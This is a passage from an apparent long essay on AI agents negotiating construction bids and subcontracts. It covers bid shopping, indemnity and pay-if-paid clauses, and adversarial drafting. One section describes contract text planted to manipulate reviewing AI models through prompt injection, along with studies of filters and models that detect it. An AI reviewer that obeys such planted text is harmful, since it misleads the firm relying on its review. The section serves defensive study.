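Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out a perfect result even at a single link, and a second link adds another point where the deal can fail. The firms can avoid some of the loss if they keep talking. When the owner rejects $1.057m, the general contractor's agent can go back to the electrician's agent, and the two need to cut $57,000 between them. Each would rather the other made the cut, and the electrician can't easily check whether the owner really refused. But an agent with a fixed percentage can't make any cut, so a firm should give its agent a target and a separate floor.

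Competition also keeps mark-ups down, since an electrician with several equally cheap rivals cannot add much. Real mark-ups usually include office overheads and an allowance for risk. These are costs, so when they are included, the surplus is smaller than the mark-up.

No published experiment seems to have had language-model agents bargain over prices at two linked levels. In Liang and Xu's simulation, the buyer never had to persuade a customer of its own.

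### A bid that rests on quotes

In a tender, the general contractor has to give the owner a price before it has a contract with anyone. If it wins, the owner can usually hold it to that price. If an electrician whose quote it used then withdraws, the general contractor has to find another and pay any difference. Two American construction cases gave opposite answers on whether a subcontractor is bound by its quote.

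In the earlier case, an employee of Gimbel Brothers, a New York merchant, underestimated the linoleum needed for a public building in Pennsylvania by about half. Gimbel sent twenty or thirty contractors a price based on that estimate. Four days later it noticed the mistake and telegraphed a withdrawal, but the James Baird Company had already submitted a bid based on the low price. Baird won the job, accepted Gimbel's offer and sued when Gimbel refused to deliver.

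In *James Baird Co. v. Gimbel Bros., Inc.* (1933), Judge Learned Hand ruled for Gimbel, the linoleum supplier. Gimbel had offered linoleum in exchange for an acceptance, and using its price in a bid was not one. Hand pointed out that if the winning contractor had backed out of the job, Gimbel could not have sued it for failing to buy the linoleum. He added that contractors who wanted protection could have insisted on a contract before using the figures.

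The later case came from a school project in California. Bids were due by 8 p.m. on 28 July 1955, and that day the secretary of William Drennan, a general contractor, took between 50 and 75 subcontractors' quotes by telephone. Star Paving's quote of $7,131.60 was the lowest for the paving, and Drennan used it in his winning bid of $317,385. When he stopped at Star's office the next morning, an engineer told him the price was a mistake, and the firm refused to do the work for less than $15,000. After looking for several months, Drennan hired another company for $10,948.60.

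In *Drennan v. Star Paving Co.* (1958), Justice Roger Traynor upheld an award of $3,817, the difference between Star's quote and the price of a replacement. Drennan had paid nothing to keep Star's offer open, and Star had not promised to keep it open. But Star had good reason to expect Drennan to rely on its quote, and to want him to, since a low quote improved both firms' chances of winning the work. Traynor applied promissory estoppel, which makes a promise binding when someone has reasonably relied on it and only enforcement would avoid injustice. Most American courts have since followed him.

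This protection does not apply if the subcontractor states that it may withdraw the quote at any time before acceptance, or if the contractor has reason to think the price is a mistake. Drennan had no such reason, because the highest and lowest paving bids in that desert area usually differed by 160%. A general contractor whose agent compares each quote with thousands of earlier ones would find it harder to argue that it did not suspect a mistake.

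### Bid shopping when asking is free

The rule in *Drennan* holds the electrician to its quote but doesn't oblige the general contractor to hire the electrician. In a 1969 case, a subcontractor argued that a contractor called Holder had accepted its bid by using it and then failing to reject it promptly. The Supreme Court of California replied that promissory estoppel requires a promise that someone relied on, and that a contractor doesn't make a promise merely by using a quote. The court has also confirmed that promissory estoppel applies against subcontractors.

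This one-sidedness allows bid shopping, in which a general contractor uses one subcontractor's quote to get a lower price from another. Suppose the general contractor has won the warehouse job with a price of $0.97m for the electrical package, based on a quote of $0.89m. If a rival electrician then agrees to $0.87m, the general contractor keeps the $20,000 saving. Shopping before the tender closes is less harmful to the owner, since competing general contractors may pass on some of the saving.

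Subcontractors defend themselves by quoting at the last minute or padding the quote with a margin they expect to lose. Some public owners also require bidders to name their subcontractors. Drennan had to name every firm that would do at least half of one percent of the work. California law restricts replacing a listed firm, which in the end gave the subcontractor in the Holder case a claim.

Traynor also barred a general contractor that has won the job from delaying acceptance in the hope of a better price, or from reopening bargaining while keeping the right to accept the original offer. When shopping for lower bids meant a week of phone calls, the delay was easy to see. If electricians have estimating agents, a general contractor's agent could get new quotes from forty of them within an hour, which a court is unlikely to call a delay.

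An agent could more easily break the ban on reopening bargaining. Suppose the general contractor's agent answers every quote by asking for a discount, as many buyers would want it to. If it does this after the award, the contractor may lose the right to hold the electrician to $0.89m. If the electrician then withdraws and the next-best price is $0.93m, the contractor loses $10,000 on the package instead of earning $30,000. It is safer to haggle before the tender closes and to accept the chosen quote as soon as the owner awards the job.

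Xu and Zhu (2026), in *Parallelism or Concession?*, model a buyer in much the same position, though their setting is online retail. A platform has accepted a customer's order and has one short period in which to buy the item. It decides how many sellers to bargain with at once, m, and the highest price it will pay any of them. If each seller accepts that price with probability q, the chance that at least one accepts is:

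1 − (1 − q)^m

Suppose electricians' lowest acceptable prices are spread evenly between $0.84m and $0.94m. A general contractor that approaches three of them needs a price limit of about $892,500 to have an 89% chance of filling the package. If it approaches ten, a limit of $860,000 gives it the same chance. Xu and Zhu prove more generally that, under fairly mild conditions, a buyer with more parallel negotiations should set a lower limit.

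Two costs limit how many sellers the model's buyer contacts: the cost of running each negotiation and the cost of getting out of extra deals when several sellers accept. In the electrical example, the expected number of extra acceptances rises from 0.7 to 1.1. If both costs are zero, the buyer contacts every seller. Agents bring the cost of each negotiation close to zero. The one-sided law does much the same for the other cost, because a general contractor that collects quotes without accepting them owes nothing to the bidders it turns down.

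The electricians bear the cost instead. If a careful quote costs $3,000 and ten firms compete for each job, the average electrician spends $30,000 on quotes for every job it wins, which is its whole profit on the warehouse if the three parties split the surplus equally. With estimating agents that produce a quote for $100, the figure falls to $1,000 and the electricians can afford to keep bidding. If only the general contractors have agents, electricians will probably quote less carefully, or only for contractors they trust. Constant requoting could also reveal a lot about rivals' prices, which might make bid rigging easier.

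Agents might also make Hand's advice practical. Drennan's office could not have negotiated 50 or more contracts in one afternoon, each conditional on winning the school job. A general contractor's agents could plausibly do so, at least on standard terms, and each contract would bind both the general contractor and the subcontractor. General contractors might not want such contracts, though, because they would lose the freedom to shop for lower bids.

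### Software that buys and sells

Researchers in automated negotiation have built simulations in which programs make linked deals. The best known is the Supply Chain Management League, where each entrant's program runs a factory. The league is part of the annual Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC).

*Supply Chain Management League (OneShot)* (Mohammed, Greenwald and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules of the simpler track, which has two layers of factories. Each day, the simulator gives the first layer fixed contracts to buy raw material and the second layer fixed contracts to sell finished goods. Factories from the two layers then negotiate privately in pairs over the intermediate product for about 20 rounds. Each agreement is binding as soon as it is made. A factory that ends the day with too much stock pays to dispose of it, and one that falls short of its commitments pays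 a penalty. The agent with the highest total profit wins.

Price hardly matters in this track because the rules allow only two consecutive whole-number prices. The difficulty is getting the right quantity when several partners may all accept or all refuse. The Standard track has a longer chain, factories that buy and sell at the same time, storage costs for unsold goods, and negotiable delivery dates. It more closely resembles a general contractor's situation, although its goods are still identical units.

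*The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winners of both tracks relied on rules of thumb for the game rather than elaborate models of their opponents, for the second year running. Three programs tied in OneShot. CostAverseAgent put avoiding losses ahead of chasing profit, AlmostEqualAgent shared the gains in proportion to agree quickly, and Rchan adjusted its targets to its estimate of the market. The 2024 winner still scored slightly higher than all three. AS0 won the Standard track by setting its minimum selling price from expected production and storage costs, so that every sale should earn something. A general contractor's agent could use the same rule with the owner if it had reliable figures for its subcontracts.

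ANAC's *Supply Chain Management League* ended its 2026 competition in August. Its site shows running leaderboards separately from the final standings. On those leaderboards, the tenth OneShot program is about 2% behind the leader, and the tenth Standard program is about 7% behind. The scores are not strictly comparable, but good programs seem to differ more when they have to buy and sell at the same time, as they do in the Standard track.

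A general contractor also buys its packages one after another, and what it pays the electrician affects what it can afford to pay the roofer. ANAC's other 2025 league tested this kind of problem by having one program negotiate with several opponents in turn and scoring it on the combination of deals. Thirty packages with ten possible prices each give 10^30 combinations. One of the joint winners, RUFL, searched a limited number of steps ahead and assigned probabilities to later deals. The other, SAC Agent, bargained as though no later deals would follow, and so did the program in third place. For now, looking ahead seems to bring little advantage, perhaps because the search runs out of memory or time before it becomes useful.

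### Paying to withdraw

A quote can be partly binding. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, proposed that automated negotiators use contracts that either side can cancel for any reason by paying a fee fixed in advance. A higher fee makes the contract more binding.

In their numerical example, a buyer needs a job done and a seller could do it, but each may soon get an offer from someone else. The buyer's outside price could be anything from 0 to 100, averaging 50, and the seller's anything from 0 to 110, averaging 55. With a fully binding contract, the buyer would pay no more than 50 and the seller would accept no less than 55, so they cannot agree.

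In the next example, the price is 52.5, the cancellation fee is 30 for the buyer and 20 for the seller, and the seller decides first. The buyer cancels if it finds a price below 22.5. An offer above 72.5 would cover the seller's contract price and fee, but the seller cancels only for an offer above about 87, because the buyer might cancel and pay it 30. Even with this strategic waiting, the buyer's expected cost falls from 50 to 45.8 and the seller's expected income rises from 55 to 61.7.

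On the warehouse job, the electrician might quote $890,000, with a $15,000 fee if either side cancels. The general contractor would then replace the electrician only for a price below $875,000, and the electrician would receive the fee. If the electrician discovered that it had missed $60,000 of work, it could pay $15,000 to leave instead of losing $30,000 on the job.

Sandholm and Lesser argue that such contracts let an agent bid on a rough estimate and do the careful calculation only if it wins. They also let a firm take on a set of tasks before arranging who will do each one, as a general contractor does. But the owner may not offer the general contractor the same way out. Drennan had to back his bid with a bond for 10% of its value. If the electrician can leave for $15,000 and the general contractor cannot leave at all, the general contractor bears any loss above that amount, much as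 it bears the loss when the notice periods in its two contracts don't match. To prevent this, the electrician's exit fee would have to cover the likely cost of a replacement, or the owner would have to accept a similar clause.

The example also assumes that each side knows the range of the other's outside offers. Nobody appears to have tested these contracts in construction. American courts may refuse to enforce a fee they regard as a penalty, so its wording would matter.

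### Errors and delays along a chain of agents

The experiments with language-model agents in three or more tiers simulate supply chains for goods, and the agents place orders rather than bargain. Most use versions of the Beer Game, a classroom exercise with four firms in a line from retailer to factory. Only the retailer sees customer demand, and deliveries take time. Small changes in demand tend to become large swings in orders further up the chain, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect.

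In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues found that agents in their best set-up cut the chain's costs by up to 80% compared with student teams, but the results were erratic. Across 30 identical games, agents built on GPT-5 mini had an average cost of 3,927 and a highest cost of 8,644. The retailer's orders hardly varied from game to game, but the distributor's and factory's orders varied widely, and the differences grew over time. Having the model answer 100 times and taking the most common answer did not help. A budget limit that stopped agents from placing panic orders cut GPT-5 mini's average cost by 25%.

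A software failure can look like a decision. In an early test for *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), 22 of 288 calls to one model returned no valid answer, and the simulation recorded each as an order for nothing. Similarly, if the electrician's quote for a tender fails to arrive and the general contractor's software treats the blank as zero, the bid to the owner comes out about $0.9m too low, so the software needs to distinguish a missing quote from a price of zero.

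Amar also reran games with identical customer demand and no failed calls. In one pair of runs, the variance of the factory's orders was 7 times that of customer demand in the first and 113 times in the second. The pilot's averages mean little because it used three small models and only three patterns of demand. Still, a contractor that tests a chain of agents once on an old project shouldn't put much trust in the result.

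Agents can also make a possible delay more expensive. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) warned agents at four firms that a port had a 50% chance of closing, and later updated the warning. The agents ordered up to about four times as much extra stock as a benchmark that matched its extra stock to the expected shortage. Most stocked up even at the two firms that did not receive goods directly through the port. On average, the warning raised costs for all four models tested, though the increase was statistically significant for only two. With the same warning, the best conventional ordering rule reduced costs slightly.

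A building job needs only one switchgear order, so the swings in weekly orders don't carry over directly, but overreaction to warnings might. Suppose the manufacturer expects to be two weeks late, and the supplier, the electrician and the general contractor each add 50% to the estimate for safety before passing it on. The additions compound like stacked mark-ups on a price, and the owner hears of a delay of nearly seven weeks.

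Better information can reduce the problem. In *Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025), agents in the Beer Game, a simulated four-stage supply chain, told each other their current orders and how those orders would change if conditions changed. When customer demand doubled, the chain settled within three or four rounds, compared with more than ten for agents without this information, and total cost fell from $7,300 to $4,251. An electrician's agent could similarly share what a two-week delay would cost it, but firms on a building job, unlike those in the Beer Game, do not share the goal of a low total cost. An electrician that has admitted a two-week delay would cost it $4,000 will find it hard to claim $15,000 when the delay comes.

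## Clauses that shift risk and drafting to exploit the other side

A subcontract sets the price and determines who pays when something goes wrong. The warehouse's electrician expects to make a $30,000 profit at a price of $890,000, but a single clause that makes it pay for someone else's mistake could cost it many times that profit. The general contractor usually writes the subcontract, so these clauses mostly move losses down the chain.

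### Indemnity

In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover certain losses that another party suffers. Suppose a delivery driver trips over a cable at the warehouse and sues the general contractor for $1m. If the electrician left the cable there, it seems fair for the electrician to pay. Under the broadest kind of indemnity, the electrician would pay even if the general contractor's own crew had left it there.

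Most American states limit these clauses by statute. The law firm Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani's *50 State Legal Matrix* (2023) counts 45 states with anti-indemnity statutes, while *A Contractor’s Guide*, a law review article on Nebraska's statute, counts 44. The statutes vary a lot in what they forbid. The weakest ones void only a promise to cover losses that the protected firm alone caused, so a general contractor that was 95% to blame for the driver's fall could still pass on the whole bill. New Mexico's statute voids an indemnity for losses that the protected firm's negligence caused "in whole or in part", as quoted in the International Bar Association's *Enforceability of the AIA C195 indemnity provision under US law*. Virginia allows indemnity in proportion to fault, according to Haynes Boone's *Construction Law Practice Tip Anti Indemnity Statutes*. Under that rule, an electrician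 that was 40% responsible would pay $400,000 of the $1m.

Pillsbury's *Shifting of Liability Nixed by New California Contractor's Law* describes how owners and general contractors in California had increasingly made the firms below them pay even for the upstream firm's own active negligence. This was then legal on private jobs as long as the upstream firm was not solely to blame. For contracts signed since the start of 2013, California Civil Code *Section 2782.05* (2011) generally voids a subcontractor's indemnity to the extent that a claim arises from the general contractor's active negligence or wilful misconduct. A subcontractor can still end up paying for a third party's mistake. In a case that the law firm Severson summarises, the court held that a negligent general contractor could recover from its subcontractor whatever the contractor owed because of other wrongdoers' acts.

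Alabama has no such statute. Its courts generally uphold an indemnity for the other party's own negligence if the wording is clear and unequivocal, according to Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani's *50 State Survey* (2021). An agent that reviews the same clause for jobs in Alabama and New Mexico should therefore reach opposite conclusions. Even a void clause can help the general contractor, because an electrician who doesn't know the law may pay anyway.

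### Payment that depends on the owner

Under a pay-if-paid clause, the general contractor owes the subcontractor nothing unless the owner pays for the subcontractor's work (Bradley, *Virginia Is for Lovers… of Strict Contract Language*, 2022). If the owner goes bankrupt without paying for $200,000 of finished wiring, the electrical subcontractor bears the loss. Without the clause, the general contractor would have to pay the subcontractor and bear the loss itself.

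A pay-when-paid clause looks much like a pay-if-paid clause, but courts usually read it as setting only the time of payment, so the general contractor must still pay within a reasonable period. The sample pay-if-paid clause in NASBP's *Pay If Paid and Pay When Paid Clauses in Virginia* makes the owner's payment a "condition precedent", meaning that the general contractor has no duty to pay until the owner pays. The difference can come down to a few words, so an agent that reads for the general topic could easily confuse the two.

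In 1995, New York's highest court held that a clause is void if it forces the subcontractor to bear the risk of the owner's non-payment, but not if it only fixes the time for payment (Cohen Seglias, *The Shifting Tide Against Contingent Payment Provisions in Construction Subcontracts*). Loulakis and McLaughlin (2022) report differing rulings in other states. A Connecticut appeals court enforced clear pay-if-paid clauses, but Nevada's supreme court refused to enforce one because it violated a statute on retained payments.

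A survey by the law firm Woods Aitken, which Construction Dive reported in 2022, listed six states whose statutes made pay-if-paid clauses unenforceable and nine more that barred them under certain conditions. The list included California and New York, but according to Venable's *Even Federal Contractors and Subcontractors Should Pay Heed to State Law* (2022), the rule in those two states comes from court decisions, so an agent that searched only statutes would miss it.

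Virginia joined the list in 2023, with a large exception. The Code of Virginia's *Required contract provisions in construction contracts* bars a general contractor from making a subcontractor's payment depend on being paid itself, unless the firm that owes the general contractor money is insolvent or in bankruptcy. The electrician is therefore protected if the owner refuses to pay, but may not be if the owner is unable to.

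### Delay, and duties from another contract

Under a no-damages-for-delay clause, a subcontractor delayed by someone else gets extra time but no money. Suppose the warehouse's steel is three weeks late and eight electricians stand idle for 15 working days, at $600 each per day. That costs the electrical subcontractor $72,000, which turns its $30,000 profit into a $42,000 loss.

New York courts generally enforce no-damages-for-delay clauses, with exceptions for bad faith or gross negligence, delays that the parties did not contemplate, delays so long that they amount to abandoning the contract, and breaches of a fundamental obligation. Washington State voids them by statute where the party receiving the work caused an unreasonable delay. Under the Code of Virginia's *Waiver of payment bond claims and contract claims; construction contracts*, a subcontractor cannot give up claims for demonstrated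 additional costs before it has supplied any labour or materials. That rule seems broad enough to cover many no-damages-for-delay clauses, though it doesn't name them.

Liquidated damages work in the other direction, against the party that finishes late. The contract sets a sum for each day of delay, and the late party owes it without anyone having to prove the actual loss. At $5,000 a day, an electrician who held up the warehouse by three weeks would owe $105,000.

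That is a lot of money for an electrician, but having no liquidated damages clause can be worse. The Perini Corporation managed the renovation of an Atlantic City casino under a contract that did not waive consequential damages, which are indirect losses such as lost profits. The work finished late, and Perini had to pay $14.5m. Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, note that this was more than twenty times its fee. Liquidated damages would have limited what the casino could claim for the delay.

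Under the penalty rule, American courts generally enforce liquidated damages that reasonably forecast the loss, but not a sum meant to punish. In California, the party challenging the sum in a commercial contract must show that it was unreasonable when the contract was made. Since 2015, English courts have asked whether the sum is out of all proportion to any legitimate interest in having the work done on time. A general contractor's subcontracts in particular can break the rule. If the contractor writes the owner's full $5,000 a day into three trades' subcontracts and all three are late, it could collect $15,000 a day while owing only $5,000.

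A flow-down clause can bring all these terms into a subcontract in one sentence, so that the electrician bears losses under a document it may never have seen. New York courts hold that such a clause binds the subcontractor only to prime contract terms about the scope, quality and manner of the work, so the subcontract must mention any other terms specifically. Some states protect subcontractors less, so an electrician's agent should ask for the prime contract first. The agent should also check that rights flow down along with duties, as they do in the AIA's subcontract form.

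### Where the risk should lie

The usual principle is that a risk should lie with the party best able to prevent it or, if nobody can do much about it, with the party best able to bear it. General contractors often justify pushing risk down the chain by arguing that the trades control their own work and so are best able to prevent problems with it.

A clause can't move more risk than the other firm can pay for. Suppose the electrical work carries a 5% chance of causing a $1m loss, an expected cost of $50,000. The electrician agrees to cover all of it but has only $300,000 of assets. If the loss happens, the electrician pays $300,000 and goes bankrupt, so its share of the expected cost is 5% of $300,000, or $15,000. The other $35,000 of expected cost stays with the general contractor, the owner or whoever got hurt.

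The shortfall also weakens the electrician's incentive to be careful. Suppose $20,000 of extra supervision would cut the chance of the loss from 5% to 2%, saving $30,000 in total expected losses. The electrician would save only 3% of $300,000, or $9,000, so it won't pay for the supervision. The general contractor still has $700,000 at stake and would save $21,000. It should be willing to pay, but only if its managers realise that the indemnity doesn't fully protect it.

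Insurance can fix this, but a $60,000 premium to cover the full $1m would use up all the surplus at this link in the chain. One policy for the whole site may be cheaper than separate policies for thirty trades.

An indemnity in proportion to fault fits this principle well, because each firm pays for what it could have prevented. Pay-if-paid fits it less well, because the general contractor chose to work for the owner and could have asked for proof of funds, while the electrician has no contract with the owner. The best argument for pay-if-paid is that it spreads losses. If the owner of a $10m building goes bankrupt, a thinly capitalised general contractor may be unable to pay thirty trades, and dividing the loss among them may do less damage than leaving it all with the contractor. Virginia's exception for insolvency is consistent with that argument.

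As with retention, a gain on price can hide a larger loss. If the electrician accepts the full indemnity in exchange for $5,000 more from the general contractor, the electrician is $10,000 worse off on average.

### Drafting that hides a term

Adversarial drafting means writing a contract so that the other party misjudges what it is agreeing to. A general contractor has a reason to hide a harsh clause, because an electrician who sees it can raise the price or refuse to sign.

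One method is deliberate ambiguity. The subcontract might require the electrician to supply "temporary power as needed". The electrician prices a few outlets for its own tools, and the general contractor later demands power for the whole site. If the extra power costs $50,000 and the general contractor has a 40% chance of winning the dispute, the vague wording is worth an average of about $20,000 to it before legal costs. If the clause had clearly required power for the whole site, the electrician would have included that cost in its quote.

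Definitions can also undo a later clause. An electrical subcontractor that checks the section on delay may think it will be paid for any "Compensable Delay", but the definition on page 3 covers only delays that the general contractor caused deliberately. Conflicts between documents have a similar effect. For example, the subcontract may give the electrical subcontractor 14 days to report a claim while the prime contract gives 7, and a precedence clause in a third document makes the stricter term apply.

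A drafter can hide a change in a long revision. The general contractor's agent might return a 300-page draft with 400 edits, most of which change punctuation and one of which shortens a notice period to five days. This method is the easiest to defeat, because ordinary software that compares two files word by word will find every edit, whether or not the drafter marked it. A language model then only has to judge which edits matter.

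A drafter can also write contract text to manipulate the software that reads it, using the kind of prompt injection that won concessions in the MIT competition. The drafter might try to steer a reviewing agent away from a subject, or state that a point is already settled so that the agent won't check it.

Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested defences against this for Ivo AI, which makes contract review software. They planted such text in commercial contracts, such as software and services agreements, and ran eleven off-the-shelf filters on them. Four of the filters flagged between 61% and 92% of the untouched contracts in the company's own collection, which would make them useless. Others flagged almost nothing and missed most of the planted text. The best filter scored the altered copy of a contract higher than the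 original about 90% of the time, but it often reacted to harmless additions too.

General-purpose models did far better when Heimann and colleagues told them what to look for. Claude Opus 4.8 raised no false alarms on untouched contracts and always scored the altered copy higher. In another arrangement, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 read everything and Opus checked only the passages that Haiku flagged. This caught 90% of the planted instructions, again with no false alarms, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus alone. Both models were worse at catching text that merely claimed a point was settled, and Opus caught less of it than Haiku. The test used fixed texts, so it doesn't show how the models would perform against a drafter who kept rewording until something got through.

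Small models may be especially likely to miss faults when given false records. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model caught 41% of faults involving outdated clauses, but only 7% when a false record listed the old clause as still in force. A Gemma model caught 32% without the false record and 31% with it. The comparison covers only nine clauses, too few to establish an effect.

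A detector is only one defence. Heimann and colleagues recommend removing text hidden by formatting before the model reads the document, and checking each of the model's answers against the clause it cites. It also helps if the reviewing agent has no power to accept the contract, so that fooling it isn't enough to get the contract signed.

### How well models find a bad clause

Most tests of contract review come from outside construction, and the results depend heavily on what the models have to find. Roy Choudhury and colleagues altered more than 7,500 contracts by adding ambiguities, contradictions, misused terms and broken references, or by removing something important. They then asked four models whether a contract had a flaw. On one of their two sets of contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught over 90% of the flawed ones, but about half of the contracts it flagged had no flaw, so its overall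 accuracy was no better than chance. GPT-4o-mini caught only 47 to 62%. Some models were particularly weak at noticing missing terms. On the other set, Llama 3.3 caught about 15% of the contracts that were missing a legally important term.

Those models were small or cheap even in 2025, but newer ones still have trouble. *ContractScrub*, a benchmark presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, uses contracts in which experienced lawyers planted misused definitions, wrong references and inconsistent language. Only one frontier model found more than 60% of the errors on average across the categories. Hidden definitions and conflicts between documents produce these same faults, so this is probably the most relevant test for an electrician worried about adversarial drafting. In *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), ten large models scored between 68 and 77% on a broader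 measure of contract understanding. Several of those models already have successors, which may do better.

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,131 questions in *Benchmarking international construction contract knowledge of large language models*. The models could answer questions that called for expertise but made mistakes on basic concepts and factual details. Their answers were relevant and clear, but weaker on accuracy, completeness and references. *AI Contract Review for Construction Firms in the Carolinas*, a guide from the trade association ABC Carolinas, cites a 2025 study in which software identified the type of clause with about 89% accuracy and who bore the risk with about 83%. If the electrician's subcontract had 40 clauses that allocate risk, software with 83% accuracy would be wrong about who bears the risk in about seven of them.

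Models seem to be better at writing contracts than at criticising the other side's. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 models found clauses that carried legal risk in commercial contracts, and the open-source ones more often wrongly answered that there was no related clause. In *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), a Japanese legal model drafted contracts that met 83% of the requirements on a term sheet, but when it reviewed a clause from the counterparty, it raised only 24% of the points on a checklist based on official commentary. The two scores measure different things, and a larger model might narrow the gap, but drafting may well be easier for a general contractor's agent than reviewing is for the electrician's.

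Models still find it difficult to draft clauses well. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) rated nearly 9,000 clauses drafted by four models and put 36% of them at the middle of five risk levels, which covers ambiguous wording. If agents write that many vague clauses by accident, it will be hard to prove that a particular one was deliberate. Repairing a bad clause takes further skill. According to *LLMs for Clause Rectification in German Employment Contracts*, the new version must be legally valid and change the original meaning as little as possible.

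Some of the errors may be avoidable. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026) reports that general-purpose models often confirm that a topic appears in the contract without checking the number given, accept a clause that meets only one of two required conditions, or miss the absence of a required statement. LegalOn sells a competing product and used a language model as the judge, so its rankings deserve little weight. But its explanation for the errors is plausible, because the general-purpose models had to check a whole contract against every guideline in one pass, while LegalOn's software asked about each guideline separately. An electrician can do the same with any model by asking separately about the indemnity, the notice period and so on.

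People still add something to AI contract work. Harvey's *Contract Intelligence Benchmark*, another vendor's test, found that lawyers working with its software did best, by 5% or more. Construction lawyers who spoke to Construction Dive in November 2025 were happy to use AI to search contracts for particular provisions or cross-check their own work, but much less willing to let it write a contract alone. Megan Shapiro, a Sacramento construction lawyer, said she would be "terrified" to hear of anyone doing so.

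### When both sides can read everything

A small electrical firm might once have signed a 300-page subcontract unread because a lawyer's review would have cost $6,000, a fifth of the profit. An agent can now read it for a few dollars. Bloomberg Government's *Generative AI Changes the Contract Game. Not Using It Is Risky*, an opinion piece, argues that missed risks and slow decisions now cost more than the review itself.

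If both sides have good reviewing agents, some tricks should no longer be worth trying. Burying edits is the clearest example, because finding them takes no judgment. Departures from a standard form are also easy to find, which may encourage firms to keep the form and negotiate a short list of amendments.

Other tricks may become more common because drafting also takes little effort. If a general contractor hides ten unfavourable terms in a subcontract and the electrician's agent has a 60% chance of finding each one, four get through on average. If that chance rises to 95%, the agent finds all ten about 60% of the time, but if the general contractor then hides twenty, it finds them all only 36% of the time. The drafter can also test a clause privately against popular models and send the version that most of them miss. Reviewing with two different models makes this harder.

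Contracts could grow longer even if both firms are honest. Each agent will suggest exceptions and clarifications that protect its own firm, and the other will answer with more. Agents can raise every point, including those that wouldn't justify a lawyer's hourly fee. Nobody appears to have measured whether contracts get longer when both sides use AI, but it seems likely unless firms tell their agents to raise only points worth more than, say, $2,000.

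An electrician who finds an indemnity clause in a contract may not be able to get it removed, because a general contractor with five other electricians waiting can refuse every change. Knowing about the clause still helps the electrician, who can add $15,000 to the quote to cover the indemnity or turn down the job.

### What the law does about unfair drafting

By default, the law favours whoever wrote the contract. Under the duty to read, a firm that signs is generally bound by the terms whether or not it read them. An electrician therefore can't escape a clause just by showing that their AI agent missed it.

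If a term is ambiguous, courts may adopt the meaning that is worse for the party that wrote it, a rule called *contra proferentem*. In the temporary power example, the electrician would then have to supply only its own outlets. But courts tend to use the rule as a last resort, after looking at the rest of the contract and how the parties behaved. Many contracts also try to exclude it by stating that both parties drafted the document. That statement may be more accurate when two agents have exchanged forty versions of a clause and neither firm can say who wrote the final wording.

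On American federal projects, a contractor that notices an obvious ambiguity before bidding is expected to ask about it, and may lose the benefit of the rule if it doesn't. If the electrician's agent flags the phrase and the electrician keeps quiet, hoping to win the argument later, the agent's report could become evidence against the electrician. When two parties understand a term differently and only one knows the other's meaning, American courts generally hold that party to it, so a general contractor's instruction to its agent to keep the phrase vague would also be damaging evidence.

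Unconscionability lets a court refuse to enforce a grossly unfair term. It usually requires both an unfair bargaining process, such as a hidden clause that one side had no real chance to negotiate, and a very one-sided result. Courts rarely apply it between businesses. A small electrical firm with a take-it-or-leave-it subcontract has a better case than most. But if software could have read all 300 pages in a minute, the firm will struggle to argue that a term on page 212 surprised it.

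American law also implies a duty of good faith in every contract, but the duty mainly covers performance and enforcement, and generally doesn't reach the earlier bargaining. English law has no general duty of good faith at either stage. German law goes further than American law and imposes duties during negotiations too. Even where no duty of good faith covers bargaining, a general contractor that planted text to mislead the electrician's reviewing model would risk a claim for fraud or misrepresentation. The contractor might argue that anyone could have read the text. Heimann and colleagues found few documented cases of such planted text outside tests, so courts have had little chance to decide which argument wins.

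Courts are more willing to help when one party knows that the other has made a mistake. Suppose the two firms agree on $890,000 by email, but the written subcontract lists $809,000. If the general contractor notices the error and signs without mentioning it, a court can correct the figure. It can do the same if the general contractor slips a change into a revision while assuring the electrician that nothing has changed. If only the general contractor's agent noticed the wrong figure, the result may depend on whether the law treats the agent's knowledge as the firm's.

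## What each party hides

A firm can profit from private information by noticing the other side's mistake and keeping quiet. There are many other ways to do so on a building job, because each firm in the chain knows things that would cost it money if the others found out.

The owner hides its budget. If the general contractor learned that the owner could pay $1.00m for the warehouse's electrical package, it would have little reason to settle for $0.97m. The owner may also have an old site report showing rock under the loading dock, and bidders who saw it would raise their prices.

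The general contractor hides information from both the owner and the subcontractors. Its price to the owner usually includes a contingency, a sum for problems that may never arise. The owner would like that money back, and the electrician would press harder for extra payments if it knew about the contingency. The schedule may also contain float, which is time that a task can lose without delaying the whole job. If the wiring can take eight weeks, the contractor may tell the electrician six and keep the other two in case another trade runs late.

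The electrician hides its true cost. It also has reason to hide its workload, since idle crews suggest it would accept a low price and a full order book suggests it might turn up late.

### Skewed bidding

On road and bridge jobs, a bidder can profit from knowing the quantities better than the owner does. The owner lists the tasks and materials with an estimated quantity for each, and bidders name a price per unit. The bidder with the lowest total at the estimated quantities wins, but the owner pays for the quantities actually used. Massachusetts and about 40 other states buy highway work this way, according to Microeconomic Insights' *The case for scaling auctions when spending on infrastructure*.

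Suppose an owner estimates that a small road job needs 1,000 cubic yards of rock removed and 5,000 tons of gravel. A contractor studies the drawings and expects 2,000 cubic yards of rock. Its costs are $50 per cubic yard and $20 per ton. It can bid at cost, or it can raise the rock price and lower the gravel price:

| Prices | Rock, per cubic yard | Gravel, per ton | Total bid | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
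| Balanced | $50 | $20 | $150,000 | $200,000 |
| Skewed | $90 | $12 | $150,000 | $240,000 |

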